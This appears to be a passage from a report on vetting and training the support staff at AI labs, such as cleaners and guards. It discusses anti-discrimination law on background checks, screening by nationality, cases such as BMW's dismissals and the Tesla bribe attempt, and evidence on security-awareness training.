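The code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission was not due to start enforcing them until a year later, so regulators have had only about four months to test how well a company's checks work.

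California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights against people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't prescribe background checks or set a standard for contractors. A lab could describe strict vetting for its researchers and very little for its guards, but because the framework is published, the public could question the difference.

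Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. Staff vetting is not among the controls it describes. An auditor could still examine vetting if a company treated it as one of its internal controls, but the accord, which President Trump called morally binding, creates no new regulatory requirements.

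Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order doesn't obviously affect who can enter a lab.

### What labs say they do

RAND's recommendations go further than these rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend insider-threat programmes from level 3, and think leading labs could probably start on them now. At levels 4 and 5 they expect vetting to government standards. Some measures at those levels may need the government's help, so they advise labs that might want these measures later to start planning their personnel security programmes now. Otherwise a lab could finish a secure building and then wait a long time for staff cleared to work in it.

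OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security in August 2025, according to Constantin. Anthropic, which says its vetting is strict, has advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator* with experience of both human and technical investigations. The advertisement describes a team that tries to deter, identify and investigate risks to the company's people and data. This suggests that Anthropic is investing in watching for problems after hiring, which a background check can't do.

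An advertisement shows only what a company wants to build, and neither company says in these statements how many people it checks, how often it repeats the checks or how many people it wrongly rejects. Anthropic's warning about false identities is about people applying to Anthropic itself. A spy who wanted to clean its offices would probably apply to a cleaning company instead, and the public statements don't make clear whether Anthropic would check that person's identity.

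## How can vetting be extended without discrimination?

Most of the vendor workers in the Google survey were non-white, and a lab that extends background checks to vendor workers can easily exclude one ethnic or religious group more than others without meaning to. Some investors and officials also want labs to treat foreign staff as a risk because of their nationality, which would be deliberate discrimination.

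### How a neutral check can exclude one group

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex, for example by refusing to let Muslims clean server halls. American lawyers call this disparate treatment and distinguish it from disparate impact, which requires no intent. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it affects a protected group more harshly. British and EU lawyers call this indirect discrimination.

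Many ordinary checks can put some groups at a disadvantage. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, more of them will fail a criminal-record check. A cleaner who has had nine agency jobs in three years has nine former employers who might not answer a reference request, while a researcher may have one. Refugees may be unable to get a police certificate from the country they fled. Matching names against a watch list produces more false matches for people whose names have several English spellings.

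US regulators have long used the four-fifths test to look for disparate impact. It divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Suppose a lab's check passes 72% of Black applicants and 92% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.92 = 0.78, so the lab should find out which part of the check causes the gap.

The test is only a rule of thumb. With 25 applicants in each group, 18 Black and 23 white applicants would pass, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 250 in each group, chance would be a very poor explanation for the same difference in pass rates. It also helps to compare failure rates, because the disparity looks much larger that way. In this example, 28% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants fail, so Black applicants fail three and a half times as often, although their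 pass rate is 0.78 times that of white applicants.

### Federal law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that it covers disparate impact, and Congress wrote this into the law in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

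The usual test for criminal records comes from *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*, a case from the 1970s. The railroad turned away anyone convicted of anything more serious than a minor traffic offence, and an appeals court ruled against this blanket ban. The courts then settled on three factors that an employer should weigh:

- the nature and seriousness of the offence
- the time since the conviction or the end of the sentence
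- the nature of the job

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, based its 2012 guidance on these factors. The Trump administration has since largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls this a dramatic shift away from a theory the EEOC had long relied on. According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott, the EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end its investigations of disparate-impact complaints.

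In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. Under the office's reading, background checks would be presumed job-related, and an employer would be liable only for arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness", as Mondaq describes it. Former leaders of the EEOC replied that many Supreme Court decisions contradict the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also criticized it for relying on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

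The EEOC withdrew its criminal-records guidance in October 2026 and plans to repeal the guidelines that contain the four-fifths test. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC scheduled the final rule for November and its effective date for January 2027, but the repeal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines.

Title VII remains in force despite these changes. An executive order can't change a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind the courts. Workers can still sue, and the *Green* decisions still stand. Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance* reported that lawyers expected employers that check criminal histories to still face legal risks.

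Still, enforcement is now much weaker for the people a lab would check. Proving disparate impact takes data on everyone who went through the check, and often a statistician. A rejected cleaner would struggle to pay for that without help from a government agency or other plaintiffs.

### California and San Francisco

State and local rules matter more to many labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco. California's Fair Chance Act requires most employers with at least five staff to make a conditional job offer before looking at an applicant's convictions. An employer that then wants to withdraw the offer must weigh essentially the three *Green* factors, send the applicant any report it relied on, and allow at least five business days for a reply.

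The state's regulations also cover labour contractors and their clients, so a lab can't avoid the law by having a cleaning company do the hiring. The regulations also protect existing workers whose records are checked because of a change in management or policy.

San Francisco goes further and, with few exceptions, bars employers from considering a conviction more than seven years old, an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, or an offence that has since been decriminalised. Federal regulations require nuclear plants to review a person's entire criminal history. An AI lab in San Francisco that wanted to do the same would have no such requirement to rely on, so it would have to ignore most older convictions.

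A second California law regulates reports from outside investigators. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

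### Britain and the European Union

The law in England and Wales limits what an employer can learn about an applicant's criminal record. Most convictions become "spent" after a set time, and an employer generally can't hold a spent conviction against an applicant. A prison sentence of up to a year is spent one year after it ends, and a sentence of one to four years is spent four years after it ends. A basic criminal-record check shows only unspent convictions. More detailed checks are available only for jobs specified in law, such as work with children, and an ordinary cleaning job at a private AI company isn't one of them.

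The EU's data-protection law allows an employer to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. This complicates the background checks in the EU's code of practice for AI companies. A lab that wants to run the same check on its guards in Paris, Dublin and Berlin has to follow three sets of national rules, which the code doesn't override.

### A cleaner and a server technician

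Two hypothetical workers show how the *Green* factors apply: a cleaner who sold a small amount of cocaine at 19, and a technician who stole laptops from a previous employer.

| Factor | Cleaner | Server technician |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Selling drugs, with no link to theft or information | Stealing computers from an employer |
| Time elapsed | 12 years, with no convictions since | 14 months |
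| Job | Cleaning an office floor alone for three hours in the evening | Replacing failed drives alone in a server hall |
| Reasonable decision | Approve | Refuse unescorted access to the server hall for now |

A drug conviction from 12 years ago does little to predict whether a cleaner would copy a whiteboard, and an employer in San Francisco isn't allowed to consider it anyway. The more serious worry is that someone might pay or deceive an evening cleaner, and the conviction is a poor predictor of that too.

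The technician's conviction is recent and involved an employer's equipment, so it is directly relevant to a job handling drives. But it doesn't justify a permanent ban from all work at the lab. Until a review in two or three years, the technician could repair equipment in an ordinary office or work in the server hall beside someone else. Before deciding, the lab should ask the technician about the circumstances, since the record might belong to someone with the same name.

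Swapping the jobs changes the result. The old drug conviction would be a weak reason to keep someone out of the server hall, while the recent theft would be a reasonable concern about a cleaner who works alone among laptops. An employer that used the same list of disqualifying offences for every job would get at least one of these cases wrong.

### How BMW's new check removed long-serving workers

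In 2008 BMW replaced the logistics contractor at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The old contractor had looked only at convictions from the previous seven years, according to the Employer Law Report. BMW required the new contractor to check everyone who wanted to keep working there. BMW's policy excluded anyone with a conviction in certain categories, however old, and treated misdemeanours the same as serious crimes.

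The new check covered 645 existing workers. Autoblog (2015) reported that about 100 failed and lost their jobs, and that around 80% of those dismissed were African American. According to Staffing Industry Analysts, some had worked at the factory for several years.

The EEOC sued BMW in 2013, alleging that the policy disproportionately excluded Black workers and wasn't a business necessity. BMW denied this. In July 2015 a judge refused to dismiss the case but denied the EEOC's request for a partial ruling in its favour, according to the ABA Journal's *BMW Manufacturing will pay $1.6M to settle EEOC suit*. The two sides settled that September, so no court decided whether the policy was unlawful.

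BMW agreed to pay $1.6 million and to offer jobs to 56 discharged workers and up to 90 rejected applicants. If all 146 shared the money equally, each would get about $11,000, some seven years after the background check. BMW had already replaced the policy. The settlement also required it to assess people individually before disqualifying them over a criminal record, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

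The four-fifths test might have missed this problem. Suppose that half of the 645 workers were Black, and so were 80 of the 100 people who failed. Then about 75% of Black workers and 94% of the others passed. The ratio of those pass rates is 0.80, which is on the threshold, although Black workers failed four times as often. Chance could hardly explain a gap that large among so many people.

BMW's guidelines also gave no weight to a worker's years of handling the company's goods without trouble, which are evidence of honesty that a job applicant can't offer. The workers' convictions were the same as before the contractor changed. A lab that switches cleaning or guard companies could easily make the same mistake, especially if its security team writes one standard for all new suppliers.

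The EEOC didn't always win such cases. In 2013 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed its lawsuit over criminal and credit checks at Freeman, an events company, after finding serious errors in the agency's statistics. The outcome can therefore depend on whether anyone kept good records of who failed and why.

### The US port-worker card

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) is a biometric card for people who need unescorted access to secure areas of US ports and ships, including dockers, lorry drivers, ships' crews and repair contractors. More than 2 million people held one in August 2025, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks applicants' identity, immigration status and criminal record, and looks for links to terrorism.

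Under federal regulations, some crimes, including espionage, treason, murder and terrorism offences, disqualify a person permanently. Other serious crimes, including robbery, fraud, bribery, smuggling and drug dealing, disqualify a person until seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison, whichever is later.

A worker whom the TSA intends to refuse can appeal if the record is wrong. Someone with an accurate record can apply for a waiver and present evidence that they are no longer a threat, such as the circumstances of the crime, restitution and their conduct since. Waivers are available even for murder, though not for espionage, treason or terrorism. A worker who is denied a waiver can ask an administrative law judge to review the decision.

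The time limits and waivers make the TWIC much fairer than BMW's old policy. But its list of crimes suits ports, where the main concerns are terrorism and smuggling. It would suit an AI lab less well, because a lab has more to fear from a thief than from a former drug dealer. Someone who sold drugs six years ago would need a waiver, while the technician who stole laptops could probably get a card, since the list doesn't include ordinary theft.

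Congress ordered an assessment of the card's security value, and a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security carried it out. The centre concluded that the vetting met the required standards, the fees were appropriate and the processing time was acceptable, according to *DHS Submits RAND Report to Congress*. These findings cover how well the government runs the checks, so a lab can't use them to judge how many attacks the checks have prevented.

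Inspections give some idea of what goes wrong after vetting. Between the 2019 and 2024 financial years, the Coast Guard recorded 888 deficiencies related to the card, such as sites whose security staff weren't qualified for their roles. It also recorded 83 violations, such as people entering a secure area without an escort. Even a fair and accurate background check would not have stopped someone from walking in without a card. The GAO found that the Coast Guard wasn't sharing the data on deficiencies and violations with its inspectors.

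### The badges withdrawn at Charles de Gaulle airport

Public regulations list the crimes that can disqualify someone from holding a TWIC. By contrast, the authorities in Paris acted on suspicion of links to Islamist terrorism when they withdrew the security badges of 72 workers at Charles de Gaulle airport between May 2005 and November 2006. Nearly all were Muslim. The workers, who included baggage handlers, security guards and mail carriers, kept their contracts but couldn't do their jobs without access to the secure areas.

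Some of the suspicions were serious. One man had often communicated with someone close to the "shoe bomber", whose attempt to destroy a Paris to Miami flight failed in 2001, according to AviationPros' *Charles de Gaulle Airport Handling Cultural Baggage* (2006). The authorities accused others of training with terrorists abroad. But many were on the list partly for allegedly attending sermons by radical clerics. That is much weaker evidence, and only Muslims were likely to have attended. Some terrorism experts criticised the government for acting too slowly, because about a dozen other suspects still worked in the most restricted areas.

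Four baggage handlers of North African origin filed a discrimination complaint in October 2006. Dawn reported that an official said the decisions to withdraw badges were based on an assessment of terrorist risk and had nothing to do with religion. By then, the police and intelligence services had investigated 180 airport workers and cleared 68, according to Aaj English TV, so not everyone they investigated lost their badge.

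Eleven workers went to court, and AviationPros' *Court in France Reinstates Badges of 2 Airport Workers* reported that four had got their badges back and that the court had turned down five others. The authorities therefore lost almost half of those nine cases. Workers with strong cases were probably more likely to sue, so the share of wrong decisions among all 72 may be lower. France's highest administrative court also ordered the return of a badge in February 2007, according to the blog Islam in Europe (2008). But the prosecutor dropped the discrimination case in 2008.

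Officials kept refusing badges in large numbers. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament cited 560 refusals in 2007 and complained that workers often got no precise reason. Workers who don't know the reason can't show that the police have confused them with a cousin, or that they went to a mosque for a funeral.

Intelligence services sometimes have information they can't reveal without exposing a source. Lyons's objection to California's disclosure law raises the same problem. One compromise is to give the worker a summary and let an independent reviewer with security clearance see the whole file. This is slower and costs more than a secret decision, but outside review in Paris found errors that the authorities had missed.

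### Export controls and citizenship

US export controls are a common reason for asking about nationality. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a company may need a licence first. Sharing can include giving someone a file, having a conversation or letting them see a diagram.

U.S. export rules don't require companies to hire only citizens. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that "U.S. persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, can see controlled material without authorisation. Employers generally can't restrict jobs by national origin, and they can restrict them by citizenship or immigration status only when a law, regulation, government contract or executive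 order requires it.

The department advises companies to ask about export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep this separate from checking someone's right to work. A lab therefore shouldn't ask all its cleaners for passports just because one of them might see something. If a cleaner can read controlled technical data on a whiteboard, the simplest solution is to clear the whiteboard, whatever the cleaner's nationality.

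In 2023 the Justice Department announced a $365,000 settlement with a company that had discriminated while trying to follow export rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The same anti-discrimination law also protects Americans. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over allegations that they had favoured temporary visa holders when recruiting for fewer than ten positions. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes job advertisements on late-night radio and a requirement to send paper applications by post.

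In Britain, the legal definition of race includes nationality, so rejecting someone because of their nationality is usually direct discrimination. The law makes an exception for proportionate measures to protect national security. EU law bans nationality discrimination against workers from other EU countries, but gives people from outside the EU less protection.

### Should labs screen by nationality?

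The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, revived calls for the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, both argued for this. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post.

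Just Security cites a report that government officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

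Labs have reason to worry that a foreign government could influence a worker who is its citizen by threatening the worker's parents, refusing to renew a passport or offering a good job at home. A lab also has more trouble checking someone's past in a country where employers don't answer its letters and the police won't share records. Nationality is easy to check, and supporters of screening by nationality can point out that both engineers prosecuted so far for secretly taking or recording AI labs' information were foreign nationals.

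But two cases can't establish how much nationality raises the risk, particularly in an industry with so many foreign staff. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to research cited by Just Security. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). In a paper for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Simon (2026) argues that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and push talent elsewhere. He favours tighter controls on clearly defined sensitive areas.

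The argument that nationality screening may lose talented researchers to competitors abroad is weaker for support staff, because a lab can usually find another cleaner. The case against screening cleaners and guards by nationality therefore has to rest on the law, fairness and how little the screening achieves.

Past cases suggest that screening by nationality would achieve fairly little. Goren was Israeli and Jens F. was German, and each offered to help a foreign power against his own country. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were American officials who spied for other countries. Alfozan was a permanent resident, so he counted as a "U.S. person" and export rules would not have kept him away from controlled technology. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, but also every other permanent resident.

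Suppose that 600 of a lab's 2,000 support workers are foreign nationals, that two of the 2,000 are dishonest, and that being foreign triples the risk. These numbers are invented to favour screening by nationality. Even so, a given foreign worker would have only about a one in 530 chance of being dishonest. Replacing all 600 with citizens would reduce the expected number of dishonest workers from 2 to 1.25. An attacker who knew about the rule could then concentrate on bribing citizens, which would undo some of the benefit.

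Just Security proposes looking at a person's contacts and conduct instead. US arms-export rules already include a similar check for some foreign employees, covering regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business ties. The depth of the check would depend on what the person can access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their status and of official lists, while the few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would face much closer scrutiny.

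A lab could ask everyone in the most sensitive posts the same questions, including citizens. That would cover an American with debts to a foreign business partner, whom nationality screening would miss. The questions could still have a disparate impact on immigrants, who travel abroad and call relatives there more than most people do. The reviewer therefore needs to distinguish a visit to a grandmother from unexplained payments, and shouldn't treat having foreign relatives as a fault in itself.

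### Testing a set of rules for fair vetting

A lab would avoid most of the problems in these cases by basing each check on what the worker can access, reviewing each doubtful case individually, telling the worker what it found, allowing an appeal, and offering escorted or less sensitive work while a review or appeal is pending.

| Rule | Where it would have helped | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
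| Tie checks to access | Goren, whose record the vetters missed although he worked in a minister's home | Catch someone with a clean record, like O'Donoghue |
| Review individually | BMW's long-serving workers | Remove the reviewer's own bias |
| Give notice | Paris workers who got no precise reason | Reveal secret intelligence in full |
| Allow an appeal | Paris workers who had to go to court | Help someone who can't afford to wait |
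| Offer other work | BMW and Paris workers who couldn't do their jobs | Remove the risk completely |

If checks depend on access, a researcher and a cleaner who can enter the same room alone at night face the same basic check. The researcher may need a further check for access to code or weights. A caterer who never leaves the public canteen might need only identity and right-to-work checks. This approach removes the most obvious unfairness, where a lab investigates its contractors' pasts but trusts its own employees. It also gives the lab a reason to reduce access, because it has fewer people to check each time it takes a room off the cleaning round.

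The rule doesn't guarantee equal results. If most guards belong to a minority and guards need broad access, a strict check for that access will still affect that minority most. The lab should count passes and failures by group at each level of access, and keep these data from the people who make the vetting decisions. If the groups are small, the lab may have to combine several years of results before the four-fifths test is meaningful.

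The harm of a wrong rejection justifies the time needed to review each flagged worker individually. In the earlier calculation, a mediocre check flagged 201 of 2,000 workers, and 200 of those flagged were harmless. Spending an hour on each file would take 201 hours. Reviewers could still be harsher on some groups than others, so the lab could hide names and photographs where possible and have a second person independently decide a sample of the files. If the two reviewers often disagree, the criteria are too vague.

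The contract with the cleaning or guard company has to cover notice and appeals, because the lab doesn't employ these workers. Otherwise the lab can tell the contractor to remove someone, and the contractor can say the client made the decision. The worker should get a copy of the record, the reason it matters for this job, and a deadline for a reply. Somebody outside both the contractor and the lab's security team should hear the appeal. California already requires some of this for criminal records, but a lab could apply the same procedure to failed references and credit checks, including at offices outside California.

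Escorted work is the most expensive part. Escorting all 201 flagged workers through a three-hour shift on each of the ten working days of a review would take about 6,000 hours of escorts' time. Moving 150 of them to floors without sensitive work would cut this to about 1,500 hours. If a job can't be moved, such as a night guard's at a small site, paying the worker to stay home for two weeks would probably cost less than a wrongful dismissal, and much less than employing an escort.

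A lab should also have a separate rule for emergencies. If it has specific evidence that a technician is copying drives, it should suspend the technician's access that day and explain afterwards. An old conviction that turns up in a routine recheck is not an emergency, especially when the person has worked there for years.

No lab has published a trial of rules like these, but a lab could test them before changing anyone's access. It could apply both the current and proposed policies to a few hundred old vetting files and count how many people get a different result. It could then add invented files, including one for a planted worker with a false identity and one for a technician who recently committed theft, to check that the proposed policy still stops them.

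## What training and working conditions help support staff report threats?

Even good vetting can't stop an attacker from approaching a worker after hiring, and the lab may learn of the approach only if the worker reports it. In the earlier formula for an attacker who asks one worker after another, *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), doubling the share of workers who report an offer helps as much as halving the share who would accept it. A lab can probably raise the share who report more easily than it can lower the share who would accept.

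### The Tesla employee who reported a bribe

In August 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $500,000 to put malware on the company's network. The FBI's account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020). Kriuchkov had met the employee in 2016 and got back in touch over WhatsApp. He flew to the United States, took the employee and two others to Lake Tahoe, paid for the group's activities and tried to stay out of photographs.

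On 3 August the two men drank at a bar until last orders. Kriuchkov stacked their phones at arm's length and explained the plan. The employee would install the malware from a USB drive or an email attachment. A flood of internet traffic would distract Tesla's security staff while the malware copied data, and the gang would then demand a ransom not to publish the data.

The employee told Tesla's security office, which alerted the FBI. By 7 August, four days after the offer, agents were watching the next meeting and recording it with the employee's consent. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*.

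The employee named the $1 million figure himself at the recorded meeting, after he had reported the original offer, though people often say he turned that sum down. At the same meeting, Kriuchkov said that someone the gang had recruited three and a half years earlier still worked for the company they had attacked. He also offered to frame any colleague the employee wanted to "teach a lesson". This may have been sales talk, but it shows a recruiter trying to use a grudge as well as money.

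According to the FBI, the employee cooperated out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to Tesla, and did not ask for money or help with immigration. SecurityWeek reports that Elon Musk confirmed Tesla was the target, and that the employee was a Russian speaker without US citizenship. A citizens-only hiring rule would have excluded the person who stopped this attack, although Kriuchkov may have chosen him partly because they shared a language.

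Public accounts don't make his job clear, so he may not have been support staff. He also had two advantages that many cleaners and guards lack: he worked directly for the company under attack, and he reached its security office.

### A guard and a receptionist who noticed intruders

On 17 June 1972, Frank Wills was working the night shift as a guard at the Watergate complex in Washington when he found tape over the latches of doors leading in from the underground car park. ASIS International writes that he assumed the maintenance crew had put it there, so he removed it. *Wills on Duty* (Ligon, 2022) describes how he came back half an hour later, found fresh tape and called the authorities. The police caught five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters, and the scandal eventually forced President Nixon to resign.

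Wills's first explanation was reasonable, and he discovered the break-in only because his round took him past the same door twice. If he could have phoned someone who knew the maintenance schedule, he might have discovered it half an hour sooner.

In 2019 Ariela Grumaz, a receptionist at Donald Trump's private Mar-a-Lago club in Florida, noticed an intruder wearing a long evening dress at lunchtime and filming the lobby. Grumaz testified that the woman's fascination with the decorations showed she had never been there before, according to the Miami Herald's *Mar-a-Lago receptionist, not Secret Service, recognized Chinese woman as likely intruder*. Grumaz could tell because she knew how people normally behaved there. A cleaner who dusts the same meeting room every night might likewise notice a new object behind the television.

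Both cases became public because somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many guards have walked past tape on a door.

### Why phishing training achieves so little

Most trials of security training involve phishing emails, because an employer can send thousands of harmless fakes and count the clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such trials, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. Employees who clicked on a fake email saw one of four kinds of training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message.

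The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered much more. About 2% of people fell for one about an Outlook password and about 31% for one about holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Hardly anyone received much training. Only people who clicked, typically 10% in each round, saw a training page, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

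Other large trials also found little or no benefit. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people who were offered voluntary training fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 who weren't offered it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) studied 4,554 employees, including logistics and shop workers, whose jobs are closer to those of support staff. The training helped mainly because the tests reminded people of the threat. Few read the content, because they lacked time or didn't think it useful. Rozema and Davis (2025) put their conclusion in their title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

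Reviews can make training look much more effective. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis that combined experiments published from 2015 to 2021, found an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. On the same scale, the effect at UC San Diego Health was only about 0.06. Ho and colleagues think attention explains much of the difference between field and laboratory results. Volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on training that an employee at work closes immediately. Some earlier workplace studies also lacked a control group, so clicks could have fallen because the later emails were less convincing.

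Email tests are also becoming less useful. The security firm Mandiant found that voice phishing, which uses phone calls, overtook email phishing as a way into organisations in 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026). Cleaners without a company email account also won't see training pages linked from an email.

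### Practising on realistic approaches

A small trial at MITRE, a US nonprofit that does national-security research, had much better results. Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024), in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, trained 72 volunteers to recognise elicitation. Half only read slides. The others read the same slides, then spent about five weeks practising on test messages and getting feedback on what they had reported and missed.

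Over the next 12 months, while both groups thought the study was over, the researchers sent them 12 suspicious messages and five harmless ones. The people who had practised reported 54.7% of the suspicious messages, compared with 31.0% for those who had only read slides. In the last test, a year after training, the rates were 42.9% and 17.6%.

Practice also led to more false alarms, with the practice group reporting 20% of the harmless messages, compared with 8.3% in the other group. If a lab's workers received ten malicious approaches and 1,000 harmless ones, practice would, at these rates, produce two or three extra real warnings and 117 extra false alarms. Checking those false alarms at five minutes each would take about ten hours, which seems worthwhile for the extra warnings.

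The trial can't show that practice would work as well for guards. The participants were volunteers, three quarters of them had security clearance, and all the tests were written messages. A guard with an impatient visitor at the door has less time to think than someone reading a message.

The effect of a warning leaflet may fade within two weeks. In early results from Bullée's telephone experiment, which excluded support staff, 46% of the university researchers who had received no warning installed the caller's software. One of the 11 people called a week after receiving the leaflet installed it, compared with six of the 11 called after two weeks. Because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval for the two-week figure runs from 23% to 83%. The experimenters also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, which probably made the leaflet look more effective.

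Bullée concludes in a summary for CREST that one round of training isn't enough, but that repeating the same message doesn't work either. A lab could instead vary the situation each month, with a locked-out engineer in one session and an unexpected repair crew in the next.

Researchers have also tried to teach people how a stranger's looks affect their trust. *Debiasing the Influence of Demographic and Appearance Cues in Social Engineering* (2025) tested this in an online role-taking exercise and got negative results. A guard who checks every badge doesn't have to judge who looks trustworthy and is less likely to single out people by race.

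### What training for these jobs should contain

No trial has tested a complete programme for guards, cleaners or caterers. The table lists what such a programme should include and how strong the case is for each part.

| Element | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of situations | A repair crew nobody booked; a new device behind a screen; money offered for a photograph | Professional judgement |
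| Permission to refuse a senior person | A director without a badge waits at the desk | Professional judgement |
| One number to call | Printed on the badge and answered all night | Indirect evidence from phishing studies |
| Paid time | 15 minutes of a shift each month | Indirect evidence that people skip training when busy |
| The worker's own language | The session and the phone line | Professional judgement |
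| Practice with feedback | A tester asks to be let in | One small trial, with office workers |
| No punishment for failing a test | The trainer explains what gave the tester away | Disputed |

Support staff need to believe that they can refuse a senior person without getting into trouble. A guard may know that nobody is allowed in without a badge and still expect a director to complain about being turned away. The lab could occasionally have one of its directors arrive without a badge and thank the guard who refuses entry.

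Support staff should be able to report an offer in the language in which they received it, because an attacker will choose whichever language works. All the recorded conversations between Kriuchkov and the Tesla employee were in Russian.

The cost is modest. Fifteen minutes a month for 2,000 support workers comes to 6,000 hours a year. At $30 an hour, the lab would pay $180,000.

The case against penalties is not clear-cut. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Among people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a training page also seemed to raise the chance of clicking again, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that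 people learn from a friendly page that clicking has no consequences, and the university's security team wanted stiffer penalties for repeat clickers.

The problem almost disappeared when the page shown after a click explained the psychological trick and told people how to report it. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The study also didn't test penalties, which could do harm that a count of clicks wouldn't show. A guard who has just let in a stranger and expects to be fired for it has a reason to keep quiet when the lab most needs to hear about it.

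### Why workers may stay silent

Even well-trained employees often don't report threats. Caputo and colleagues cite an earlier MITRE study in which only 35% of employees told their organisation about an unmistakable approach from a foreign adversary on LinkedIn. They also cite research showing that people in classified workplaces underreported colleagues' suspicious behaviour even though reporting was mandatory.

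Reports from support staff can also get lost if they must go through the staff's own employer. A guard might tell a shift supervisor, who tells the guard company's site manager, who tells its account manager, who tells the lab. If the supervisor and the two managers each pass on 80% of what they hear, only 51% of the guard's reports reach the lab. That loss would cancel the whole benefit of practice in the MITRE trial. The account manager also has a reason to keep quiet, because a report that a guard let in a stranger could lose the company the contract. A phone number that reaches the lab directly avoids both problems, and the lab can inform the contractor afterwards.

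In some jobs, turnover is so high that annual training leaves many staff untrained at any given time. Suppose a cleaning company replaces as many people each year as it employs, with departures spread evenly. If it trains everyone once a year, on average 37% of the cleaners at work will have joined since the last session. Monthly sessions would cut this to 4%.

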